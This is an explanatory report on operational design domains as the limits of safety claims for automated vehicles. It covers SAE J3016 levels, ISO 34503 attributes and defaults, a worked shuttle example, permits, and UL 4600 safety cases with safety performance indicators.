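# Operational design domains as the boundary of a certification claim

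## What an operational design domain is and what it does to a safety claim

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a manufacturer has designed an automated system to work. The term comes from automated driving. If a carmaker builds a function that drives a car on motorways, and an authority approves it only for dry roads in daylight, the approval does not cover a trip on the same motorway at night in snow, even though the car and its software are unchanged. A crash on that trip would not show that the authority had misjudged the function on dry roads in daylight, nor would a safe arrival support the approval.

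Nobody can test a car in every condition that roads, weather and other people produce, so engineers list the conditions under which they are prepared to defend the car's safety and limit their argument to those. A certification claim states that a system is acceptably safe under stated conditions, and an assessor or an authority can accept or reject it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted the same idea in its guidance on machine learning in aviation. The idea is harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, because their suppliers release them without a fixed list of uses, and somebody would have to write one before a claim could be limited to it.

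### The definition and the driving levels

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE is an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries. J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One example is a feature that drives only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Another is a vehicle that stays on a military base and runs only by day, at 25 miles per hour or less. The conditions apply jointly, so a feature that needs both daylight and clear lane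 lines has one ODD with two variables, and it works as designed only while both conditions hold.

The first version of J3016, issued in January 2014, used "driving mode" rather than "operational design domain". SAE International later dropped the phrase as imprecise and too narrow to cover many relevant conditions. The newer term has spread well beyond SAE. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats the J3016 definition almost word for word.

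J3016 also sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to how the driving task is divided between human and machine. The driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. Up to Level 2, a human drives, with at most some help in steering and speed control. From Level 3 upwards, the machine performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, and SAE International calls it an automated driving system (ADS).

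Systems at Levels 3 and 4 both have a limited ODD, but they differ in who must act when the car is about to leave it or when something breaks. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. That person need not watch the road but must respond when the system issues a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds in the meantime. At Level 4, the system must be able to bring the car to a minimal risk condition without human help. This is a stable, stopped state, such as on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. The person in the driver's seat counts as a passenger and may be asleep.

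A reader learns little from the label "Level 4" without knowing the ODD that goes with it. SAE International warns against reading a higher level as a better system, and its example of airport shuttles shows that a higher level doesn't imply a wider domain either. Shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, because physical barriers keep other traffic out and the course never changes. A Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on the website NewlyPossible.org, treats the level and the ODD together as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do.

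J3016 lists the ODD of a Level 5 system as "unlimited", but its detailed text requires only that the system be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably handle. Its makers may not restrict it by weather, hour or place on technical grounds. In a white-out, on a flooded road or on glare ice, however, it may pull over and wait for conditions to clear. SAE International also allows a car that can manage every road in the United States to keep its Level 5 label if legal or business reasons prevent it from crossing into Canada.

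So Level 5 does have a boundary. SAE defined it by reference to human ability, so an assessor has no list of conditions against which to check a particular road on a particular night. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for specifying an ODD (ISO 34503), describes Level 5 more loosely, as operation that is possible everywhere, which taken literally goes further than J3016.

### The conditional form of the claim

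Call the domain D and the highest acceptable risk r. A claim confined to an ODD then has this form:

*If the conditions lie in D, the risk is at most r.*

Risk might mean the expected number of serious crashes per million hours of driving. J3016 provides terms for describing the operational design domain, D, but someone else has to set the risk limit, r, and claim that a system meets it.

A conditional claim of this kind can be false only where its "if" part holds, so to refute it, a critic must find conditions inside D in which the risk exceeds r. The claim does not apply outside D. People can misread this in two ways. "Approved for dry daylight" does not mean "dangerous in snow", since the function might work well there and nobody has argued the point either way. The more serious mistake is to treat the approval as a general mark of quality and be as confident in the function on wet roads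 as on dry ones.

A developer who cannot prove the claim for a large D can try a smaller one. According to guidance from the University of York, the developer may need to restrict the defined conditions further if the evidence does not show enough safety within them. Restricting D is legitimate, but it makes the claim less useful as well as easier to prove. A claim about an empty domain is true of any system, however unsafe. An assessor therefore needs to check both r and how much of the intended use D covers.

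D also needs a boundary that people can check without looking at how the system performed. If D includes "fair weather" and nobody has defined it, a developer can argue after an accident in drizzle that the weather was not fair. In the extreme case, D is defined as the conditions in which the system is safe, which makes the safety claim true by definition and therefore uninformative. The introduction to ISO 34503 comes close to this when it describes the ODD as the conditions in which a system can drive safely. That is probably loose wording, because the standard elsewhere calls for an objective boundary and refers to the conditions in which the system is *designed* to operate safely. J3016 avoids the problem because its definition refers to what the system was designed for and does not mention safety.

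"The risk is at most r" can mean that the risk stays at or below r in every condition inside D, or only that it does so on average. The average depends on how often each condition occurs, which engineers call the operational profile. Suppose a function causes 1 serious crash per million hours on dry roads and 6 in light rain, D includes both conditions, and r is 2 crashes per million hours. In a town where it rains during 10% of driving hours, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5, so the claim holds. If the fleet moves to a town where it rains during 40% of driving hours, the average rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3, and the claim fails even though the cars never leave D. Under the stricter reading, the claim fails in both towns, because the risk in light rain is three times the limit.

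The two readings also differ when D is narrowed. A claim that holds in every condition of D also holds for any part of D, but a claim about the average over D may not. In the first town, the average claim was true for dry roads and rain together but false for rain alone.

What a passenger or a city council wants to know, moreover, is the risk of the whole trip or the whole fleet. If a share p of the driving happens outside D, then

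*overall risk = (1 − p) × risk inside D + p × risk outside D.*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk inside D is exactly 2, that one hour in a hundred falls outside D, and that the risk there is 500. The overall risk is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 500, or just under 7. The claim about D is still true, but more than two thirds of the crashes happen in the one hour in a hundred that it doesn't cover, which is why a claim about D is rarely enough on its own.

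For that reason, the University of York guidance calls for more than safe driving within the defined conditions. The vehicle must also detect when those conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by arriving at a minimal risk condition. A proof of safety inside D does not establish that the vehicle can do this, because these requirements concern what happens at the edge of D and just beyond it, where a developer has the least evidence.

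### Design domain and real conditions

The ODD is a specification of one product. ISO has a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions that a driving system will meet where it is deployed. These may include snow that the manufacturer has not planned for. Several manufacturers' products may have to work in the same target domain. A third term, current operational domain, covers the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

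ISO 34503 is not quite consistent about how the target domain and the ODD relate. It states that the target domain will often be larger than the ODD, then that one can generally expect the ODD to include all of the target domain, and finally that either can be larger, depending on the design. The second statement makes most sense as a requirement, since an operator who wants to run a system in a given town should want one whose ODD covers that town. It is too optimistic as a description of practice, because ISO 34503 also states that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that can occur in the target domain. The standard concludes that the system needs a built-in way to fall back safely when it meets conditions outside its ODD.

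However, briefly failing to meet an ODD condition does not always count as leaving the ODD. J3016 gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues by using its map, its other sensors and the car in front until the lines reappear. When they later fade for longer, the system asks the person to take over. SAE International does not consider the first episode necessarily an exit from the ODD, because the system determines when a change in conditions requires a fallback. This is sensible engineering, but it blurs D, because the written condition was clear lane lines and the system drove for a few seconds without them. A careful claim would include the tolerated gap in D, for example as a maximum time or distance without visible lines.

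The phrase "operational domain" means different things in road and aviation documents. ISO uses it for any set of operating conditions, whether in a real place or an artificial test. EASA's guidance uses it for the conditions in which the whole AI-based system is designed to operate, and uses "ODD" more narrowly, for the machine-learning part of that system.

### Who accepts a claim, and what the documents are worth

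The same safety claim carries different weight depending on who vouches for it. In certification, an authority or an accredited body confirms in writing that a product meets stated requirements. Type approval certifies a design. In Europe, an authority examines a vehicle type before sale, and its approval then covers every car the maker builds to match. The United States uses self-certification, in which carmakers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, and the regulator can test the vehicles and order recalls afterwards. In an independent assessment, someone who had no part in the design examines the evidence and gives an opinion. That opinion may persuade an authority, an insurer or a court, but it is not permission to sell or operate the product.

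J3016 is a vocabulary, not one of these routes. SAE publishes it as a "Recommended Practice" for voluntary use, and it imposes no requirements. SAE International states that the manufacturer assigns the level and determines the ODD, that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level, and that nobody should call a feature unsafe or non-compliant merely because it does not meet the definition of Level 4. The manufacturer may base the ODD on revenue or risk management as well as technical limits. A published ODD is therefore a declaration of design intent, and an assessor should treat it as the premise of the safety argument, not as a finding.

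An interview in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) describes the aim as keeping J3016 at the level of a "Constitution" while other task forces work out definitions in specific areas. The latest edition found for this report is from April 2021. ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). By the end of October 2025, ISO had marked that text for revision, so the wording may change.

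UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, is a standard for safety cases. It was first published in 2020, and the current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added self-driving trucks. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The ODD describes that environment. UL calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so full conformity with the standard does not prove that a vehicle is safe.

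UL 4600 also assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision. It generally covers the vehicle's part in a handover, but not whether a human driver stays alert and can properly accept control. The safety argument for a Level 3 function depends on that driver, who must take over at the edge of the ODD, so the developer needs another basis for that part of the argument.

EASA's documents are guidance on the way to becoming rules. Its main technical text is a concept paper on AI, which it has issued in stages. Issue 02 dealt with AI that assists people and AI that cooperates with them. EASA has since put a Proposed Issue 03 out for a ten-week consultation, with added material on further techniques such as reinforcement learning. (The paper has its own Levels 1 to 3, which grade AI systems in aviation and do not correspond to SAE's driving levels.)

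EASA moved towards regulation on 10 November 2025, when it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment on AI trustworthiness, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). In it EASA proposes detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act, together with guidance and acceptable means of compliance, which are ways of meeting a rule that the agency recognises in advance. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice was due in 2026 to bring this general framework into the regulations for particular fields of aviation. At the end of May 2026, the newest entry in EASA's list of public consultations, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, was an update of the rules for aerodromes.

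## How to write the domain down

Defending a safety claim within a domain requires a written definition of that domain. The definition should be clear enough that a developer, an assessor and an accident investigator would agree on whether a given moment on the road fell inside it. The writer has to choose the attributes, set a measurable limit on each, state which combinations are excluded, and explain how to treat anything the definition doesn't mention.

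### Choosing attributes

ISO 34503 provides a checklist of attributes, arranged as a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, lanes, signs, junctions and bridges. A lifting bridge counts as scenery even though it opens for boats, because its location does not change. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, light, and data connections. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

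Much of this tree comes from Britain. Khastgir (2020) set out a very similar one in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, which BSI published as PAS 1883. ISO drew on PAS 1883 for its international standard, and BSI then turned PAS 1883 into *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to applying that standard.

Naming a branch of the tree includes everything below it in the domain. If a developer writes only "rain," the domain includes cloudbursts. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, the developer must go down a level and write "light rain."

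A developer can start the description from categories of road or from a map. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an American industry programme, recommends a map because engineers apply labels such as "arterial" and "collector" subjectively and inconsistently, whereas anyone can check whether a street is on a map. AVSC (2020) describes four steps: identify the routes, record their fixed features and local weather, test the system on them to find what it must avoid, and write a narrative for the public. However, the developer must revisit the description whenever the route changes, for example when long-term roadworks begin.

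### Setting limits that people can measure

ISO requires an objective measure for every attribute. For rain, Khastgir gives these classes in millimetres per hour: light below 2.5, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and cloudburst above that. AVSC sets the first two limits at nearly the same values but has no class above heavy.

Rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir requires the writer to state, along with the intensity, the time and area over which it applies. Suppose a domain allows up to 7.6 mm/h, and a shower falls at 20 mm/h for ten minutes of an otherwise dry hour. The average over the hour is 20 × 10/60, or about 3.3 mm/h, which is within the limit, but the average over any minute of the shower is 20 mm/h, which is far above it. The writer can also include a duration in the limit itself, as in ISO's example of a boundary that allows heavy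 rain for up to two minutes.

Visibility also has a precise definition, the meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which air reduces a standard beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Khastgir warns that visibility relates to human sight, so it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. An assessor may therefore learn little about a radar from a fog limit in metres.

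Most weather terms have the same gap. According to AVSC, a developer may write "moderate rain" into a domain even though the vehicle never measures rainfall. The phrase stands in for how much the rain blocks the sensors, and it gives the public a rough idea of when the service will run. AVSC also says that such terms may not suit an inquiry into how a system should have behaved. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, also note that these descriptions rest on a human understanding of how conditions vary. An assessor who wants to rely on the rain limit should therefore ask what the vehicle or its operator measures, and how that quantity relates to millimetres per hour.

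### Excluding combinations

In a list of separate limits, each limit applies independently, so a domain that allows speeds up to 70 km/h and allows rain also allows 70 km/h in rain. A writer needs a conditional sentence to express ISO's example of a system that may drive at 70 km/h when it is dry but only at 40 km/h when it rains.

Tables are poorly suited to conditions that depend on each other. Khastgir presents one invented domain both as a checklist and as text. The checklist allows motorways but has no place for the exception, given in the text, that the vehicle may not use them in the rain.

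Text can also lose information. Khastgir also reproduces a real domain, from a trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, as both a checklist and text. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", without giving a figure, and the text allows both without limiting their depth. However, the text includes weather limits that the checklist doesn't, including 10 mm/h of rain and wind of up to 15 m/s. Neither version mentions fog or gives the vehicle's top speed, although PAS 1883 makes speed an attribute.

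### Reading what the text leaves out

Whether that trial's domain included fog depends on the default. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that writes standards for automotive development and testing, has developed a language for describing domains called OpenODD. In the concept paper for it, ASAM distinguishes two defaults. In a permissive description, anything the writer does not mention is inside the domain. In a restrictive one, anything unmentioned is outside. A blank page therefore describes a vehicle that can go anywhere under the permissive default, and one that can go nowhere under the restrictive default. (AVSC uses "permissive" differently, for any condition that the system can handle.)

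ASAM recommends the restrictive default for the description as a whole, while allowing individual statements to include or exclude conditions. It quotes Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021), which argues that real-world conditions missing from the catalogue of attributes should fall outside the domain under J3016's definition, because a developer is unlikely to have designed specifically for something unforeseen. A restrictive description excludes these conditions, while a permissive one leaves their status unclear.

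The restrictive default excludes anything the description leaves out. If the description left out a quantity that is always present, such as lane width or temperature, the vehicle would never be allowed to start. ASAM advises writers to give ranges for numerical attributes whichever default they choose.

UL 4600, the standard for safety cases, instead puts unstructured surroundings in scope by default, so a developer who does not want to argue about them has to disclaim them in the safety case. Forgetting to mention something therefore gives the developer more to prove under UL 4600, whereas under the restrictive default it only makes the claim smaller.

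Conditions that the domain description doesn't mention can be treated as either excluded or included, and both defaults have a use. Excluding them is prudent when an operator is deciding whether to let a vehicle start a trip. But the same default favours the developer when an assessor is deciding what the safety argument must cover, because each omission narrows the claim.

### A shuttle in eleven lines

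Consider an invented electric shuttle that carries passengers around a business park at low speed. Its developer might write the domain as follows.

| Attribute | Limit |
|---|---|
| Area | One mapped loop of 3 km, with its junctions and crossings |
| Road type | Minor roads with a speed limit of 30 km/h or less; shared space |
| Lane width | At least 3.0 m on minor roads |
| Surface | Asphalt or paving, dry or wet; standing water up to 20 mm; no snow or ice |
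| Rainfall | Up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute at the depot |
| Visibility | At least 200 m (meteorological optical range) |
| Wind | Gusts up to 15 m/s, averaged over three seconds |
| Air temperature | 0 to 40 °C |
| Light | At least 10 lux at the road surface |
| Shuttle's own speed | Up to 25 km/h |
| Permitted road users | Pedestrians, wheelchair users, cyclists, cars, vans and buses |

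The developer adds two rules about combinations. In rain above 2.5 mm/h, the shuttle may go no faster than 15 km/h. When the light is below 2,000 lux, Khastgir's threshold for daytime, the shuttle may not enter shared space. In a final sentence, the developer adopts the restrictive default, so any attribute in ISO's taxonomy that the description does not mention is outside the domain.

Suppose the shuttle is on a minor road at 22 km/h in rain of 5 mm/h, and everything else is within its limits. Each line of the table allows this on its own, but the first rule about combinations does not, so the shuttle is outside its domain. It can return by slowing to 15 km/h, because it can control its speed, unlike the weather.

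The description so far lets an assessor reach an answer by taking a reading from each instrument, but it works less well on days when something unusual happens on the loop.

If a shop beside the road catches fire, smoke could cut visibility to 50 m along a short stretch of the loop while the air at the depot stays clear. The developer said where to measure rain but not where to measure visibility, so an assessor could judge the shuttle to be either within or outside the visibility limit.

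The fire engine is an easier case because it is not among the permitted road users, so the default excludes it. Awkwardly, the same default also puts the shuttle outside its domain when an ambulance merely drives past.

The shuttle's domain permits pedestrians, including a firefighter giving hand signals, but it does not specify whether the shuttle must understand those signals. ISO leaves the behaviour of other road users to test scenarios, which are a separate kind of document. An assessor who reads only the domain cannot tell whether the safety claim covers a vehicle that ignores the firefighter.

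Workers have closed part of the road with cones, leaving a lane 3.2 m wide, which is enough for the shuttle. ISO's taxonomy includes temporary structures such as roadworks, and the developer did not mention them, so the restrictive default puts them outside the domain. But under another ISO rule, when a domain names a zone, everything inside that zone belongs to the domain unless the writer explicitly excludes it. The mapped loop is such a zone, so this rule puts the roadworks inside the domain.

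The developer cannot drop the zone rule, because the description would then need a separate line for every kerb, lamp post and drain cover on the loop. A better description would limit the rule to features on the map when the developer approved it, and deal with temporary changes separately.

A storm has passed, the wind has dropped to 5 m/s, and a tree lies across the road. The tree is no longer the roadside vegetation that PAS 1883 lists under fixed structures, and it is not a road user. The nearest entry is surface contamination, for which Khastgir gives leaves, oil, mud and rocks as examples. Unless someone classifies the tree that way, no line in the table covers it, and a computer checking the shuttle's readings against the limits would pass them all and report that the shuttle is inside its domain.

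Connected Places Catapult's argument leads to the opposite answer, because the developer did not design for the tree. But the developer's final sentence excludes only the attributes in ISO's taxonomy that the description doesn't mention, and a tree lying in the road may not be in that taxonomy. A restrictive default excludes things missing from the taxonomy only if the writer says so explicitly.

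The shuttle should stop in front of the tree on either reading, but a collision counts against the safety claim only if the tree is inside the domain. The developer could settle this by adding a line that puts stationary obstacles above a certain size inside the domain. Similar lines would cover roadworks and emergency vehicles.

### What the obvious lists omit

One could keep adding lines in this way indefinitely. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) argue that anyone validating a self-driving car must consider far more than the area where it may drive. They listed the factors they had found to matter, hoping to start a public master list.

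Koopman and Fratrik list objects such as street dining, parades, funeral processions, draft animals, cargo spills and low-flying aircraft. They also list events such as a civilian directing traffic, a police officer pulling the vehicle over, a passenger in distress and an attempted carjacking, as well as common rule-breaking, such as crossing the road far from an intersection. The shuttle could encounter many of these on a dry day while operating within all its numerical limits.

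The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* gives a related list of what a domain should describe. The list includes traffic laws and social norms, how the vehicle communicates, how fresh its infrastructure data is, and how often it is expected to encounter rare but in-scope things such as toll booths and police stops. These expected frequencies would give an assessor part of the operational profile.

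AVSC's method addresses part of the argument, because a developer who has driven one loop for months will know about the market stall on Fridays and the corner that floods. But a storm can bring down a tree on even a familiar route, and Koopman and Fratrik consider any such list unlikely to be complete. Their list is most useful as a set of questions. An assessor can ask whether each entry is inside the domain, and if the answer is unclear, the domain description is missing a line.

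### Descriptions that a computer can read

Engineers want to check domain descriptions with software, partly because test programmes may involve thousands of scenarios. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD on 3 April 2025. Its common data model lets a developer write a domain as a spreadsheet, in a structured text format called YAML, or in ASAM's language for test scenarios, and translate it between these formats.

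The concept paper requires every statement in the language to be true or false for any given set of conditions, so that a situation is either in the domain or out of it. One of the two draft notations resembles a database query. In it, the rule that a vehicle may use motorways only in dry weather becomes "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain". A tool can then select the test scenarios that lie inside the domain, merge two domains, or look for contradictions.

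Formal notation does not prevent mistakes of meaning. In one of ASAM's draft examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 80 km/h, but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. The query-style version correctly rules out the higher speeds in heavy fog, but it then lists the lower speeds as suitable "except when" there is heavy fog, which on a plain reading forbids the vehicle to drive in heavy fog at all. A computer would apply that rule as written, so someone who knows what the developer intended still has to read the description.

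ASAM asks writers to assign every attribute in the catalogue to one side of the boundary, but accepts that the catalogue can never be exhaustive. OpenODD could therefore expose the shuttle's missing line on roadworks, which are in the catalogue, but not its missing line on fallen trees until somebody added them as an attribute.

The industry does not yet use its basic terms consistently. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, blames ambiguous definitions for many misunderstandings about domains. At ASAM's technical seminar in 2026, Andreas Richter of Volkswagen said the industry is not always clear about the terms "ODD", "taxonomy", "service area" and "scenarios", according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. He called for definitions that both people and machines can read without ambiguity.

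### The domain in permits and approvals

An approval turns the developer's description into a condition that an authority can enforce. California's rules have required companies applying to deploy driverless cars to disclose the domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. In September 2021, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced a permit for Cruise that covered designated parts of San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, including in light rain and light fog. The hours and speed are easy to check, but the announcement gave no figures for "light".

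In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 governs the type approval of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. The manufacturer describes the domain in the documents it files with its application. Member states keep the power to regulate where such vehicles may run. A town that receives an approved shuttle may therefore still have to work out whether the approved domain fits its streets.

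Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorisation to specify, for each self-driving feature, the "locations and circumstances" in which a vehicle can travel autonomously. This plainer phrase serves the same purpose as "operational design domain", a term the Act does not use. The phrase leaves the degree of detail to the authorisation, so the questions about smoke and cones would arise again there.

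Sometimes the authority writes part of the domain itself. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, restricts these systems to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Such a restriction is practical for one kind of motorway feature, but no single list of roads could suit all automated driving systems, which include shuttles, taxis and lorries. The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum set itself a target of June 2026 for adopting a regulation on this wider category.

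### Drawing the boundary around the failures

One objection is that this lets a developer find where the system fails and then exclude those places from the domain. ISO does leave the boundary to the manufacturer's discretion, and it expects the domain to grow or shrink during development. AVSC regards the domain as part of the product's design, which outsiders cannot specify except by imposing particular limits. It also holds that a third party cannot discover the complete domain by testing. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer's description.

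Shrinking the domain is often the right thing to do. If the shuttle loses sight of cyclists in heavy rain, it should stay in the depot when heavy rain falls. That exclusion visibly reduces the hours of service. But the operator cannot keep "pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans" off the loop, and the shuttle will meet them in normal service. Excluding them would remove those collisions from the safety claim without preventing them. For every exclusion, an assessor should ask who will keep the vehicle out of the excluded condition and how they will know about it in time.

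The usual reply to sceptics is that regulators and buyers can refuse a domain too narrow to be useful. ISO provides for this. A city council can describe the conditions it needs covered, put that description in the procurement contract, and compare it with what the developer offers.

ASAM works through such a comparison for an imaginary city with heavy traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, but no lorries. The vehicle can handle at most medium-density traffic, and it cannot handle cyclists, fog or snow. It also drives at no more than 50 km/h, while other traffic in the city reaches 60 km/h. The speed difference is acceptable as long as the vehicle can cope with faster traffic around it. The other gaps are not acceptable, so ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself in that city.

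This reply is convincing for conditions that both sides have thought to list. A council will notice that a vehicle cannot cope with cyclists, but it will have more trouble judging a long series of small exclusions that each sound reasonable, unless it estimates how much of the driving they remove in total. If the council and the developer work from the same taxonomy, they are also likely to overlook the same things, and their descriptions will match even though both omit, for example, fallen trees. A default like UL 4600's protects the council better against such omissions, because a developer who wants to leave something out of the safety case has to name it first.

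## How UL 4600 ties the safety argument to the domain

UL 4600 requires a developer who excludes a condition from the ODD to argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk (UL, 2023). In one of its examples, the ODD excludes snow, but the safety case still covers snow because it can start unforecast during a trip. The developer argues that the vehicle can still stop in its lane, and gives evidence that it snows so rarely in that town that an occasional car stopped in a lane is an acceptable risk. In another example, the ODD excludes unpaved roads without lane markings. The developer must show that maps and geofences will keep the vehicle off them, and that someone will quickly identify roads that have lost their markings during resurfacing.

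This duty replaces one that human operators used to perform. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that older safety practice limits a claim to a defined environment and relies on people to stay inside it, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. A driverless vehicle has no such person, so its developer has to show that the vehicle will stay inside the ODD, for example by not starting a trip outside it.

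### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is structured as a tree. The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its ODD. The developer divides this claim into narrower ones, explains why they would together establish it, and repeats the step until a test, an analysis or an inspection can support each claim at the bottom.

UL 4600 does not supply the tree. Its core chapters set out requirements in numbered clauses, followed by "prompt elements", which are topics for the developer to address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that UL grades these elements as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and marks others as pitfalls. Broadly, a developer must address every mandatory element, may set aside a required one only if it cannot apply to the vehicle, and must give a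 reason for departing from a highly recommended one. Recommended elements are optional.

UL also requires a few specific documents, such as a hazard log, but leaves the design process to the developer. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," said Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

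Much of the evidence comes from work that developers do under other standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that work as built but still behave dangerously, for instance because low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera. Its current edition (ISO, 2022) extends it to all levels of driving automation and adds a clause on the period after customers start using a function. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems as a whole. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) recommend combining it with UL 4600, using the ISO document for risk criteria and validation metrics and the UL standard for the structure of the argument. UL permits developers to use such standards but requires none of them. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor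 to UL 4600, describes it as an umbrella over the others in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*.

According to Koopman and Widen, the industry tends to apply ISO 26262 by analysing hazards one at a time and calling a vehicle safe if none carries an unreasonable risk. UL 4600 instead defines safety by the risk of the whole vehicle, and highly recommends summing the separate risks. Forty hazards that each cause 0.1 serious crashes per million hours might all pass individually, but together they cause 4 per million hours.

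### What the standard requires of the domain

UL 4600 addresses the written definition of the ODD, how completely the evidence covers the ODD, how the vehicle handles ODD violations, and how the developer deals with change. Its prompt elements help the developer find what the definition omits.

The tests have to cover the ODD, which in turn has to cover what the vehicle will meet. In *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020), Koopman suggests measuring test coverage against a detailed taxonomy of the domain, since a map boundary gives little information about road markings, local traffic rules or whether the trees have leaves (which can affect how a vehicle locates itself by laser). A gap in the ODD may look like a software fault. If a vehicle slides on cobblestones, or misjudges a group of twenty runners in formation near a military base, the cause may be that the ODD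 description omits them.

Koopman proposes measuring how often the vehicle leaves its ODD and what share of those violations it detects. A developer can count detected violations directly, but can find the missed ones only by investigating incidents afterwards. Koopman allows that an incomplete ODD might be acceptable if the vehicle could always detect when something had forced it out. This would be hard to achieve, because nobody will have designed a detector for a condition they didn't think to list.

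UL includes both product updates and changes on the road in the scope of the safety case, such as new types of vehicle and changes in how people behave around driverless cars. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 requires developers who update their software to mitigate the risks of the update and to consider whether their safety indicators need updating too.

### One branch, from the top claim to a test

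The invented shuttle that circles a business park at up to 25 km/h can serve as an example again. Its developer might argue for the safety of pedestrians like this:

- Within its ODD, the shuttle operates at an acceptable risk.
  - Within its ODD, it rarely injures pedestrians.
    - It steers around pedestrians it has detected, or stops if it cannot.
    - It detects pedestrians at least 15 m ahead, and misses at most 1 in 1,000.
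      - The developer understands the ODD well enough to choose the test conditions. (Evidence: an analysis of the ODD.)
      - The shuttle meets the limit in those conditions. (Evidence: 3,000 staged encounters without a miss.)

The claim about steering or stopping follows an example Koopman gave in a webinar, reported in UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023). The claim about understanding the ODD comes from a presentation by McDermid (2020), who places it under the broader claim that the specification is sufficiently free of gaps.

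The developer also needs to report false alarms. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the draft of UL 4600 on which the committee voted required at least two measures to support a claim about perception: how often the system misses real objects, and how often it reports objects that are not there. A shuttle that detected pedestrians everywhere would never miss one, but it would keep braking unnecessarily and throw standing passengers off balance.

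The ODD determines much of this branch. Its limits on light and rain set the test conditions, and its list of road users determines who takes part in the staged encounters. Its speed limit explains the 15 m detection distance. At 25 km/h, a shuttle that brakes gently at 3 m/s² needs about 11.5 m to stop, including 3.5 m travelled during a half-second delay. If the developer raised the limit to 40 km/h, the shuttle would need about 26 m. The test results would still be true, but detection at 15 m would no longer support the claim that the shuttle can stop in time.

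### Indicators that can falsify a claim

Tests before launch cannot show that a claim will stay true, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. The shuttle's developer could record how often the shuttle first detects a pedestrian at less than 15 m, and set the threshold at 1 in 1,000. If the rate in service exceeds that, the claim is false and no longer supports the argument above it.

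Ratiu and colleagues explain that a claim can fail even when its indicator stays within the threshold. For example, the shuttle might miss people who never appear in its log.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries. Leading indicators, which might include late detections or unexpected emergency stops, are meant to give warning before harm happens. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, because a developer who relied on them would learn about a weakness only after it had caused harm.

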